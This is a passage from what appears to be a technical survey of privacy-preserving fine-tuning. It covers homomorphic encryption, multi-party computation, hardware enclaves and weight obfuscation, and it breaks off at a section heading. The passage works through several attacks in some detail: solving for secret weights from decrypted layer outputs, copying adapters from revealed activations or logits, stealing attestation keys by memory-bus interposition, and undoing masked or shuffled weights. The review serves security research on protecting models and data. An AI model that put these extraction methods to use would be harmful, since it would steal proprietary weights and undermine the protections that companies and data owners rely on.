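An attacker could also stitch mismatched stages together and train the resulting model until they fit. Before that training, the stitched model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Bringing a stitched Llama 3.2 1B to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to reach that level from scratch. That is strong protection for a model that cost many millions to train. But Long and colleagues treated every layer as a separate stage, which gave the attacker the largest possible number of mismatched boundaries. Stages of several layers would leave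 fewer boundaries to repair and might need less training.

A more direct attack requires the same text to pass through the model at two different times. In the example, the attacker would see (1, 3) become (1, −3) and, with a second input, (0, 1) become (0, −1). From these two pairs, it could work out that the combined transform flips the sign of the second coordinate. For Llama, the attacker would need about 2,048 independent vectors, which a few pages of repeated text might supply. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent, but operators would have to guard against participants who are also customers and can submit the same text twice.

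The scheme assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker or group controls more than a small fraction of the machines. Suppose there are S stages with R copies each, and the attacker controls a fraction p of all machines. To get a matching set, the attacker must hold every stage within three consecutive steps. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of this over T steps as

1 − [1 − (1 − (1 − p)³ᴿ)ˢ]ᵀ⁻²

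With 20 stages, 10 copies of each and a million steps (almost a year at one every 30 seconds), an attacker with 1% of the machines has about two chances in a million of succeeding. An attacker with 5% is almost certain to succeed. The formula assumes that machines get new random places at every step, so rules that keep them in the same stage would lower the risk. The method still depends on having many participants, so three hospitals and a company could not use it this way, because each would control a large share of the machines.

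Long and colleagues have so far simulated the system only on single machines, without real network delays or timing attacks. They also acknowledge that if nobody can assemble the model, nobody can inspect its weights for safety problems or easily shut it down.

Long and colleagues designed Unextractable Protocol Models to keep weights secret, and they allow the code and training data to be public. They contrast this goal with federated learning's focus on data privacy. Whoever runs the first stage works directly on the text, so a hospital could put its notes into such a system only if it ran that stage itself. Even then, the next participant would receive the hospital's activations.

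## Encrypted fine-tuning and what its outputs reveal

In split fine-tuning, the company can recover most of the hospital's text from the activations it receives. Homomorphic encryption prevents this by letting the company compute on activations it can't decrypt. But the hospital has to decrypt the results to use them, and because the results depend on the weights, they reveal information about the weights. How much they reveal varies greatly between protocols.

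### Computing on numbers the server can't read

A toy version of homomorphic encryption needs only whole numbers. Suppose the client's secret key is 7 and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. To encrypt a number, the client multiplies a random value by the key, then adds ten times the number and a little noise. It sends the random value and the total.

| Number | Random value | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
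| 1 | 40 | +1 | 40 × 7 + 1 + 10 = 291 |
| 2 | 90 | −1 | 90 × 7 − 1 + 20 = 649 |

Suppose the server has the weights 2 and 1 and needs to compute 2 × 1 + 1 × 2. It doubles the first pair and adds the second, which gives 170 and 231 (1,231 before wrapping). The client subtracts 7 × 170 from 231 and gets −959, which wraps to 41. It rounds this to 40 and divides by 10 to get 4.

Anyone could guess a key of 7, but a real key consists of thousands of digits. The noise matters as much as the key's length, because without it a server that knew a few of the encrypted numbers could solve equations for the key. With noise, solving them becomes the "learning with errors" problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve at realistic sizes.

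### Zama's protocol for open models

Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, use a scheme of this kind to tune a public model. The team works at Zama, an encryption company. The client keeps its data and its LoRA adapter, and the server does the heavy multiplications by the base weights W. For each such multiplication:

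1. The client rounds its activations x to 8-bit whole numbers, encrypts them and sends them.
2. The server multiplies them by W and returns the encryption of Wx.
3. The client decrypts Wx and adds its own adapter term, BAx.
4. The client carries out any steps that aren't plain multiplication, such as the softmax in attention, and encrypts the result for the next layer.

The two sides handle the gradients the same way during the backward pass. The adapter never leaves the client, so the server has no update it could use to reconstruct text. If the server follows the protocol and the encryption holds, it learns nothing about the notes or the adapter.

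Frery and colleagues timed one encrypted training step on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and activations 2,048 numbers wide. A 16-token sequence took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on one laptop graphics card, or about 216 seconds per token. At that speed, one pass over 30,000 notes of 500 tokens each would take about 103 years. The work divides easily among servers, so a thousand such cards could in principle finish in about five weeks.

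Two experiments suggest that the method learns properly. In the first, the model trained without encryption but with the same 8-bit rounding. After 2,500 steps on maths problems, it reached a perplexity of 1.2391, against 1.2381 at full precision. This required a separate rounding scale for each token and each weight channel; with one fixed scale per matrix, perplexity was 33. Frery and colleagues then compared encrypted and unencrypted training directly, but only for the first five steps, where the two loss curves nearly coincided. The rest of the run would probably match too, though small errors could build up over thousands of steps.

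Because the base model is public, a hospital could train it on its own hardware instead of using the protocol. Even the laptop GPU in the test has enough memory for LoRA training of a compressed model seven times larger. Zama's approach makes sense for a data owner who can't buy or run even that much hardware and can wait a very long time.

### How a client could solve for secret weights

A company that used the same protocol with a secret model would reveal the model's weights, even though the protocol never sends W to the client. The derivation below doesn't come from Frery and colleagues, and it doesn't expose a flaw in their protocol, because they state that the base weights are public.

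Suppose the company's secret matrix W has the rows (a, b) and (c, d). During training, the client encrypts x = (1, 2) and decrypts Wx = (4, 10). For another token, it encrypts (3, 1) and decrypts (7, 15). It now has four equations:

a + 2b = 4 and 3a + b = 7

c + 2d = 10 and 3c + d = 15

The left-hand pair gives a = 2 and b = 1, and the right-hand pair gives c = 4 and d = 3. The client has the whole matrix. In general, if it places n independent inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the matching outputs as the columns of Y, then

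Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹

where n is the number of inputs that W takes. Encryption is no obstacle, because the client holds the key and the protocol requires it to decrypt every Wx.

Most matrices in Llama 3.2 1B take 2,048 inputs. Each token supplies one pair per matrix, so five notes of 500 tokens would normally be enough. The widest matrices take 8,192 inputs and require about 17 notes. The decrypted values contain small rounding errors, so a real client would collect extra pairs and look for the W that fits them best. It could do all of this with the values it receives in ordinary training. A client willing to cheat could send (1, 0) and read off the first column, (2, 4), directly.

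*SLIP* makes the same argument about any protocol that gives the user a layer's exact inputs and outputs, and the argument also applies to adapters. In *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model*, Zhang, Zheng and Bao (2025) consider a public base model on the client's machine and a secret LoRA adapter on the server, and warn that the client could easily calculate the adapter. Their remedy disguises the adapter's computation so that extracting the adapter would require solving a version of the learning-with-errors problem. It took 1.61 seconds per token with ChatGLM2-6B, but it covers inference and not training.

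### Encrypting every layer

The client can't solve for W one layer at a time if it never sees the values passed between layers. In *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the server does all the training under encryption. The client sends encrypted token embeddings, and the server trains a LoRA adapter that is encrypted under the client's key. The base weights stay on the server unencrypted. To use the model later, the client sends encrypted text and decrypts only the final answer.

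This divides control of the tuned model in an unusual way, because the company stores the hospital's adapter but can't read it, and the hospital can't run the adapter without the company's base model. New patients' notes also stay encrypted, which neither offsite-tuning nor split fine-tuning achieves.

The price is that the server can only add and multiply. It has to replace every other function with a formula built from those two operations. Softmax is especially awkward because it involves exponentials, division and finding a maximum. Rho and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian kernel, which scores two tokens by the distance between their vectors and needs only the exponential of a negative number. They approximate that by

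eˣ ≈ (1 + x/2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ)

With k = 7, the server adds 1 to x/128 and squares the result seven times. For x = −1, this gives 0.366, while the true value of e^−1 is 0.368.

Unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA saves time here by keeping the encrypted weight matrices thin. In X(W + AB) = XW + (XA)B, A and B are the only encrypted weights (Rho and colleagues multiply from the other side). In their tests, multiplying an encrypted matrix by a readable one was 4.6 times faster than multiplying two encrypted ones. Together with the Gaussian kernel, LoRA cut the time for a training step from 424 seconds to 61.

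These times are for a model with only two layers, yet one pass over SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, took 130 hours. Across six language tasks, the encrypted model averaged 0.662, compared with 0.707 for full fine-tuning without encryption. Accuracy on SST-2 fell from 89.9% to 81.9%, though Rho and colleagues call the overall loss minimal. About two thirds of the average loss comes from the switch to LoRA and the Gaussian kernel, and the rest appears under encryption. The unencrypted scores are the best of ten runs, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

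*FELID* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) made the same design eight times faster. Every multiplication adds noise to an encrypted value, so the server must refresh the value after several multiplications. A refresh takes more than 100 times as long as a multiplication. FELID packs several texts into each encrypted block and needs 2.5 times fewer refreshes. It processes a batch of 16 texts in 650 seconds. At that rate, one pass over 30,000 short texts would take two weeks, and the model is far too small to write a discharge summary.

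Rho and colleagues say their method doesn't protect the base weights in a strict cryptographic sense and doesn't address model stealing. The hospital sees only final answers, so it can't solve for the weights by the method described above, but it can still train a copy of the model on those answers.

Some methods encrypt much less. In *SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), federated clients encrypt the most sensitive columns of their adapter updates. This hides those columns from the server but does not protect weight privacy, because every client still holds the model. Kanpak and colleagues consider training under encryption impractical for models of the size they use. Their clients train locally on unencrypted data and encrypt only the contribution they upload, under a key split among the clients. The server then combines the contributions and answers queries without anyone decrypting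 the shared classifier.

### When the adapter belongs to the company

The adapter may also belong to the company. Suppose the company has built an adapter that writes discharge summaries with an open base model, and wants to improve it by training it on the hospital's notes, then sell it to other hospitals. The base model is open and needs no protection, but the hospital must not see the adapter and the company must not see the notes.

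Three published designs come close to this. Each hides the data from the company, and each gives the data owner some result computed with the company's model:

- **SAP**, by Shen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, is a form of split learning. The customer adds noise to its activations before sending them, and the vendor's part of the model includes the adapter. The vendor returns the output. The customer, who holds the correct labels, sends back the gradient at that output.
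- **PrivTuner**, by Li, Yu and Zhao (2024), in *PrivTuner with Homomorphic Encryption and LoRA*, has the server run the model and the adapter on encrypted data. The data owner decrypts the predictions, calculates the loss and returns it so that the server can update the adapter.
- **SecP-Tuning**, from *SecP-Tuning* (2025), uses secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which the parties compute on numbers that they have split between them. The data owner receives the model's outputs and uses them to improve a short trained prompt.

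MPC hides each number by splitting it into shares, much as the masks in secure aggregation hide a phone's update. If arithmetic wraps around at 100, the number 12 can become the shares 37 and 75, which add up to 112 and wrap around to 12. SecP-Tuning splits both the text and the developer's model between two servers that must not collude.

SecP-Tuning also avoids the backward pass, which takes a lot of time and communication in MPC. One step of full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large with 512-token inputs took about 10 minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic. SecP-Tuning instead tries many variations of the prompt and moves towards those with the lowest loss, so it needs only the model's outputs.

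### Copying the adapter from one batch

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, showed that the results these designs reveal are enough to copy the company's adapter. The data owner knows the public base model and its own inputs. It creates an adapter of the same shape, runs the same inputs through it, and adjusts it until the results match those it received:

minimise Σ ‖g(X; θ̂) − o‖²

Here X is a batch of inputs, o is what the protocol revealed, θ̂ is the attacker's adapter, and g uses θ̂ to compute the same kind of result as o. For SAP, o consists of activations from the last adapted layer, and for the other two, it consists of logits, the raw scores the model gives to each possible answer.

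The target was a rank-4 adapter on the last eight layers of RoBERTa-large. The company had already trained it on up to 4,000 of its own examples, and the protocol then tuned it on 16 examples per class from the data owner. Xie and colleagues measured how often the copy and the fine-tuned original assigned the same label to test inputs. A passive attacker used only its normal batch of 32 examples. An active attacker added 512 public sentences to the batch as extra queries but excluded them from the loss.

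The table shows the percent agreement after one training step. The baseline is a model the data owner trained alone on its own few examples.

| Task | Baseline | SAP, passive | PrivTuner, passive | PrivTuner, active | SecP-Tuning, passive | SecP-Tuning, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 88–91 | 99.2 | 93.2 | 97.8 | 91.0 | 94.3 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 90–92 | 99.5 | 93.8 | 98.3 | 92.0 | 94.7 |
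| AG News (topics) | 90 | 98.6 | 90.0 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 93.9 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 72 | 93.0 | 66.7 | 87.8 | 69.1 | 82.9 |

A passive attacker can copy the adapter using activations. The SST-2 copy was also as accurate as the original, at 90.6% against 90.4%. Logits are much less dangerous. Xie and colleagues' summary gives about 94% agreement for logits, but a passive attacker gained at most about three points over the baseline and fell below it on RTE. All the serious leaks from logits required the extra sentences.

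A rough count explains the difference. The adapter has 131,072 parameters. If the company returns a vector of 1,024 numbers for every token, 32 sentences of 17 tokens supply about 557,000 numbers, more than four per parameter. The logits for the same batch supply only 64 numbers. Adding the 512 extra sentences brings the total number of logits to 1,088, which is still far too few to determine the adapter's exact parameters but enough for a functional copy.

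Xie and colleagues count the active attacker as honest-but-curious because the protocol lets the data owner choose its inputs. That is technically right, but the company could easily spot a batch of 544 texts where it expected 32, even if every text is encrypted. A limit on batch size would slow this attack, but it wouldn't help against SAP's activations. It also might not help much with a model that generates text, because such a model outputs a score for every word in the vocabulary at each token, instead of two scores per sentence.

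The attack doesn't contradict the security proofs of these protocols, which allow the data owner to see the results. In the original SecP-Tuning, the tuned prompt belongs to the data owner, so there is no company adapter to steal. Xie and colleagues replaced the prompt with a company adapter to make the comparison possible.

### Training without revealing any result

VeilTune, the protocol that Xie and colleagues propose, runs the entire training step in MPC, including the backward pass:

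1. The hospital runs the first 16 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers on its own machine. These layers are public and have no adapter.
2. It splits the resulting activations and the correct labels into shares and sends the company one share of each. The company splits its adapter in the same way.
3. The two sides compute the last eight layers, the gradient and the adapter update on shares. Neither sees a prediction, a loss or a gradient.
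4. After the last step, the hospital sends the company its share of the adapter. Only the company can put the finished adapter together.

Adding shared numbers is easy, because each side adds its own shares. Multiplying by a public weight is just as easy. Multiplying two secret numbers x and y takes help from a dealer, who hands out shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product. Suppose x is 12, y is 5, a is 70 and b is 33, so that ab is 2,310, or 10 after wrapping at 100. The two sides reveal x − a = 42 and y − b = 72, which look random to both. They then compute shares of

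xy = ab + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)(y − b)

which gives 10 + 1,386 + 5,040 + 3,024 = 9,460, or 60 after wrapping. The dealer must not collude with either side. A company that learned that a was 70 could add it to the 42 and recover the hospital's 12.

Standard MPC software trains badly because it handles only a limited range of values. For example, its inverse square root is accurate between about 0.1 and 100, but the optimiser mostly needs it for numbers below 0.1. VeilTune writes each number as u × 2ᵉ, with u between a half and one, so it needs an accurate formula only for u and can then rescale the result. Replacing VeilTune's functions with the standard ones made the gradient wrong by a factor of hundreds of millions.

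Another kind of error comes from rounding. After each multiplication, both sides shorten their shares separately, and very occasionally the result is off by about four billion. A training step involves millions of multiplications, so such failures are common. They are also easy to recognise, because a corrupted gradient has entries around ten million, while normal entries are around one or less. The protocol checks whether any entry exceeds 10 and computes a secret bit s, which is 1 if the step is sound and 0 if it isn't. It then sets

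new value = old value + s × (proposed value − old value)

A corrupted step therefore changes nothing, and neither side learns that it happened. Without this check, accuracy on RTE fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to the level of random guessing.

### Accuracy and cost

The table shows test accuracy in percent. The results for SecP-Tuning and for tuning all weights come from the SecP-Tuning paper.

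| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning all weights | 85.4 | 91.8 | 86.4 | 58.6 |
| SecP-Tuning | 88.1 | 85.2 | 81.3 | 53.0 |
| Same adapter as VeilTune, trained without MPC | 86.7 | 92.0 | 87.6 | 66.5 |
| VeilTune | 86.4 | 90.3 | 87.0 | 65.0 |

Secrecy lowers VeilTune's scores by at most 1.7 points. VeilTune scores 5.3 points higher than SecP-Tuning on average, mainly because training an adapter works better on these tasks than training a prompt.

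On a fast local network, a full VeilTune training run on SST-2 took 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes of traffic per party. SecP-Tuning took 8.8 hours and 14.2 terabytes, and tuning all weights in MPC took 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes. But SecP-Tuning hides the developer's entire model, while VeilTune hides only the adapter. Because the base weights are public, VeilTune can leave two thirds of the layers outside MPC and multiply by the weights in the rest without communication. A company with a secret base model would lose both savings, so these figures don't show that VeilTune would be faster or use less traffic in that case.

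The SST-2 run used only 32 training sentences, averaging 17 tokens. Over a simulated 200 Mbps internet connection, it took 28 hours, and the Yelp run, with texts of about 100 tokens, took more than five days. At the Yelp run's rate, one pass over 30,000 notes of 500 tokens would generate about 640 terabytes of traffic and take about two weeks on the local network or more than five months over the internet. Attention also takes more computation per token in longer texts, so the true figures would be higher.

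Rounding failures would be a more immediate problem. VeilTune skipped about 10% of steps on SST-2 and half on Yelp, whose longer texts require more multiplications. If failures keep growing in proportion to text length, only about one step in 32 would succeed with 500-token notes and the same batch size. Smaller batches would help, as would a safer rounding method, though it needs more communication.

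### What VeilTune leaves open

The security proof assumes that both sides follow the protocol. *SEEK* (2022) shows that in some protocols for running a secret model on private data, a client can break this assumption by shifting its shares by any amount without the server noticing, then use the resulting predictions to extract the weights. VeilTune gives the hospital no predictions during training, so this attack doesn't apply directly, but the proof doesn't cover a party that tampers with its shares.

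The company learns the length of every text, unless the hospital pads them all to a fixed length, which takes extra computation. It also gets an adapter trained on the hospital's notes, which may have memorised parts of them. Xie and colleagues do not examine attacks on the finished adapter. The company can also choose the adapter's starting values, and the server in MineGrad did this to capture text. Here the company would see only the result of 100 to 150 steps, which makes such an attack much harder. The hospital could add differential privacy, but the noise would have to be added within the joint computation, which Xie and colleagues did not test.

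The hospital receives nothing from the training. To use the adapter on new patients, it must either send their notes to the company or run another encrypted protocol. Either way, it could use the answers it gets back to copy the adapter.

The table shows what each side can read in the protocols as published. "Server" means the company or whoever computes for it.

| Protocol | What the server can read | What the data owner can read | Who can read the tuned part |
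|---|---|---|---|
| Frery and colleagues | Public base weights | Public base weights and every layer's output | Data owner |
| Rho and colleagues | Base weights | Final answers | Data owner, though the server stores it encrypted |
| SAP | Most of the model, noisy activations and output gradients | The first layers and the model's output | Server |
| PrivTuner | Base weights and the loss | Predictions | Server |
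| SecP-Tuning | One share of the model and the text on each of two servers | Logits | Data owner |
| VeilTune | Public base weights and text lengths | Public base weights | Server, after the last step |

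## Secure hardware: running private weights on someone else's machine

The encrypted protocols that hide both the notes and the weights are far too slow to train a model that writes discharge summaries. In an enclave, the processor decrypts the notes and weights inside a hardware-isolated area and computes on them at close to normal speed, while software outside that area can read only encrypted data. The company could then put its weights on a server in the hospital's building. The notes would stay there, and the hospital would not be able to read the weights. Both sides would have to trust the maker of the chip.

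### Gemini in the customer's building

Google already offers its Gemini models this way through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs on customers' premises. At the launch in August 2025, the air-gapped version, which needs no outside connection, was generally available, and the connected version was in preview (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

For the connected version, the customer buys a particular Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors, and a Google technician installs the software. Google Cloud lists one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which runs in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and whoever controls the physical machine beneath it can ordinarily read its memory. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* explains that with TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, the processor isolates the virtual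 machine and encrypts its memory. Nvidia's graphics processors have a similar feature, and Dell says the model and the data stay encrypted from system memory to graphics memory.

Encrypted memory is no use if the wrong program is running inside it. The owner of the weights therefore asks for an attestation, a signed hardware report of which code the enclave is running. In general, it works like this:

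1. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that belongs to that chip.
3. A checking service verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.
4. If both are in order, the owner releases the key that decrypts the weights, and the virtual machine decrypts them in protected memory.

*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes the last step for Confidential Space, a service in Google's own data centres. The on-premises version presumably handles this step similarly. On premises, attestation also continues after start-up. The server must stay in contact with Google, and if this "heartbeat" stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. This would soon disable a stolen server, but a long internet outage would also shut down the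 hospital's model.

### What the hospital and Google can see

The hospital's staff would send their prompts to an address inside the building. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, this lets customers keep all their data on their premises and within their local network. The hospital can read every prompt and answer, but not the weights. It has to trust Google's software not to copy prompts into the outgoing traffic, since Google supplies and manages everything that runs on the server.

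The server still sends some traffic outside the building. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* lists connections for attestation, management, model downloads and a "recitation check service", but doesn't explain what the last one sends. In other Gemini products, recitation means an answer that repeats existing text too closely, so the check may need something derived from the answers. A hospital should find out what the check sends before entering any patient's notes. Google also learns the server's identification numbers and network addresses, and its monitoring service collects performance metrics.

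In July 2026, the connected version was still a preview. The terms in Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API* limited customers to evaluation and testing and barred them from showing its output to third parties. A hospital therefore couldn't have used it to write a discharge summary for a patient's family doctor.

### Customers can run the model but not tune it

Google's documentation describes no way for customers of the connected version to fine-tune Gemini. The overview names two functions, chatting with a model and listing the available models. When Google announced the product, Shirodkar (2025) argued in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that retrieval eliminates the need for tuning. Retrieval searches the customer's documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt.

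For discharge summaries, the server could look up several of a doctor's earlier summaries and ask Gemini to write in the same style. This creates no trained weights that could memorise patients' details. But a few examples in a prompt may not teach the model as much as training on 30,000 notes would, and the server has to process the examples again for every answer.

Google does offer tuning in its own data centres. In late 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced general availability of tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer model than the one on the customer's server. To use this service, the hospital would have to upload its notes to Google.

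Confidential Space comes closer to what the hospital and an outside company need. Lugani and Narjala report that it now supports Nvidia's Hopper graphics processors, so several parties can pool their data for training while hiding it from one another and from Google. The hospital and the company could agree on a training program and upload their encrypted notes and weights. Each would release its key only after attestation showed that the agreed program was running.

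Both parties would have to read that program carefully, because attestation would still confirm that the agreed program was running even if it wrote the base weights into its output file. The program also has to deliver the tuned adapter to somebody, along with any text the adapter has memorised.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves in current servers. They used equipment that cost under $1,000 to observe all the traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory (The Hacker News, 2025). They extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, including in some cases secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had come out weeks earlier.

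SC Media attributes the weakness to the fact that Intel and AMD chips encrypt memory traffic deterministically. The same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repetitions.

Stolen attestation keys are especially dangerous for model owners because an attacker can use them to sign false reports. An unprotected machine can then pass for a protected one and receive the decryption key for the weights. The researchers showed that the stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics processors.

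AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. SC Media reported that Intel plans none either. Their position is defensible for cloud customers who mainly fear hackers and prying administrators, because the attack requires physical access to the machine, according to SecurityWeek.

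It is much less reassuring for a company whose weights sit in a customer's building, because the customer can open the server at any time. Google's certified server uses DDR5 memory and TDX, both of which the researchers targeted. There seems to be no public report of anyone stealing Gemini's weights this way, and a hospital has little reason to try, though a competitor posing as a customer would have more reason.

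The patients' notes are safer from such an attack when the server is on the hospital's own premises, because the hospital guards the machine. A third company may host the server instead. For example, Cirrascale, a cloud provider, began offering Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud in 2026. A dishonest host with physical access could try to extract both the customer's data and Google's weights.

### Disguising weights on phones

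Enclaves on phones usually have little memory and no access to the chips that run AI models quickly. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that an enclave without such a chip took 164 seconds just to read a 512-token prompt with Llama 3 8B on a small test computer with a phone-type processor.

Many researchers have therefore tried partial shielding. The phone's ordinary processor does the large matrix multiplications with disguised weights. The enclave stores a secret record of how the weights were disguised and uses it to correct each result.

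Suppose the company has tuned a public model and wants to hide the new weights. One layer has three columns of three weights. The company disguises each column by multiplying it by a secret number and adding a secret multiple of a shared mask, here (0, 0, 1).

| Column | Public model | Company's tuned model | After scaling | After adding the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0, 2) | (10, 1, 2) | (20, 2, 4) | (20, 2, 64) |
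| B | (0, 10, 1) | (1, 10, 1) | (3, 30, 3) | (3, 30, 43) |
| C | (7, 7, 3) | (8, 7, 3) | (16, 14, 6) | (16, 14, 86) |

The company then shuffles the masked columns, so the ordinary processor receives them in an unknown order. For the input (1, 1, 1), masked column A gives 20 + 2 + 64 = 86. The enclave subtracts 60 for the mask and divides by 2 to get 13, the result the tuned column would have produced. The enclave does little work because it multiplies the input by the mask only once for all the columns.

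### Why a public relative helps the attacker

Many earlier schemes only scaled and shuffled the weight columns. That fails if the attacker has the public model the company started from, because scaling changes a column's length but not its direction. The scaled column (20, 2, 4) points about 6 degrees away from public column A, 38 from C and 83 from B, so the attacker can identify it as A despite the shuffling. The attack works because fine-tuning moves weights only slightly, the same property that helped Chen and colleagues read text from split fine-tuning.

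The mask hides the column's direction. The masked column (20, 2, 64) is 61 degrees from public column A and 60 degrees from C, so an attacker who picked the closest match would be wrong.

But all the masked columns share one mask direction, which makes their third coordinates unusually large in the example. An attacker who ignores that coordinate in both models compares (20, 2) with the public columns (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7), and A is again the best match by far, at 6 degrees. The attacker then finds that a scale of 2 and a mask amount of 60 best turn public column A into the masked one. Undoing both gives (10, 1, 2), the company's secret column. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of columns, and standard software can find the direction they share.

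### Defences and breaks

TransLinkGuard, published in 2024, shuffles each layer's weights into a secret order, and only the enclave can put the values passed between layers into the matching order. CoreGuard, a later design by some of the same researchers, also relies on secret orderings but uses the enclave less often.

In 2025, *Game of Arrows* showed that five widely used schemes preserved the directions of the weights. Its attack, ArrowMatch, found the hidden order by comparing these directions with those in a public model, then used the protected model's answers to work out the lengths. The paper also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a shared mask as in the example above. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did little better than an attacker using only the model's answers. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) recount these results in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*.

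In February 2026, Saini, Jiang and Liu broke a TransLinkGuard-type system without using a public model related to the private one (*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*). In such a system, the ordinary processor holds a vector before the enclave receives it, and gets it back after the enclave has added random noise and shuffled its entries. If the noise were fresh each time, nobody could match the two versions. But the enclave must later subtract the noise's effect on the result, and calculating that effect takes a full matrix multiplication, which the enclave was meant to avoid.

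The practical shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors and their effects in advance and mix them in new proportions each time. If the enclave has prepared only (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for example, every mixture leaves the third number unmasked. A real system stores more noise vectors, but far fewer than it needs to cover every direction. Attackers who collect enough masked vectors can work out which directions the noise doesn't cover and use them to recover the secret order.

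Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take just over three hours. They also showed that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. The same shortcut let them evade the hidden tests that two other systems, Soter and TSQP, use to check that the ordinary processor is computing correctly.

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak with ArrowRevelio, which removes the shared mask in the way described above. It uses only the public model and the disguised weights, without querying the protected model. Across six combinations of model and task, it matched 99.92% to 100% of the hidden columns. The rebuilt versions of BERT, GPT-2 and the image classifier ViT gave the same answers as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs, and their accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the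 originals'.

ArrowCloak's designers had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as "learning with errors", the problem behind the encryption schemes discussed earlier. Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. A proof must show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. The designers had shown only that ArrowCloak's equations could be rewritten to look like that problem, which doesn't make them hard to solve.

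Liu and colleagues also tried masks with more than one direction on a BERT model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. With 64 directions, the attacker's copy still agreed with the original 95.5% of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48%, about the level of guessing, although the attack still identified nearly every column. But BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, and for a 768 × 768 matrix, removing a 512-direction mask takes more multiplications than the original calculation, so the enclave would gain nothing from handing the work over.

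In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues examined seven published schemes in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. Each scheme uses one or more of four operations: changing a few weights, adding a low-rank mask, scaling columns and shuffling columns. Their attack, Collapse, targets any combination of the four. They report that it extracted close copies of models protected by ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. The tests covered BERT, ViT and two small Qwen language models.

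Some of these schemes change the disguise regularly so that an attacker can't collect many observations of the same one. But each change gives the attacker a new view of the same weights. Collapse lines up four of these views and separates the part that stays the same from the changing masks, much as Horwitz and colleagues recovered a base model from its tuned versions. It then compares the result with a related public model and fine-tunes it on a small set of examples that the attacker has labelled by querying the protected model.

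Partial shielding needs a mask that hides the weights but takes the enclave little computation to remove. A completely random mask would hide them well, but Zhou and colleagues point out that removing it would take as much computation as the original multiplication. A mask that is easier to remove needs a simple structure, and attackers have exploited that structure each time. Zhou and colleagues propose adding two operations that mix rows and columns. With these operations, the attacker's copies were on average no better than copies made from the model's answers alone. But they tested only the existing version of Collapse, not one adapted to the new defence, and they don't claim that their method is secure in general.

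### Putting the whole model in the enclave

A different approach is to run the entire model inside the phone's enclave. TZ-LLM does this with TrustZone, the enclave technology in many phone processors. Attackers who control the phone's operating system then never see any weights, disguised or not.

The first obstacle is memory. Llama 3 8B takes up about 8 gigabytes when each weight is stored in 8 bits, and phones have at most 24. Permanently reserving 8 gigabytes would leave too little memory for other apps, but clearing space and loading the encrypted model from storage for each use would add 11.6 seconds before the first word. TZ-LLM loads and decrypts the layers in the order the model needs them, and starts computing with the first ones while the rest are still loading.

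The second obstacle is the neural processing unit, the chip that speeds up AI models. Other apps need it too. Its full control software has about 60,000 lines of code, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. Wang and colleagues put only the part that starts secure jobs into the enclave, about 1,000 lines, and left scheduling and power management to the ordinary system.

Compared with running the models outside the enclave, TZ-LLM increased the average wait for the first word by 5% to 28%, depending on the model and the task, and slowed later words by less than 5%. That is a modest slowdown for a method that doesn't need to disguise the weights. But TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, and Wang and colleagues exclude physical and side-channel attacks from their threat model. TZ-LLM also only runs models and doesn't train them. Training needs more memory because the enclave would have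 to store intermediate results for the backward pass.

### ObfuscaTune and LoREnc

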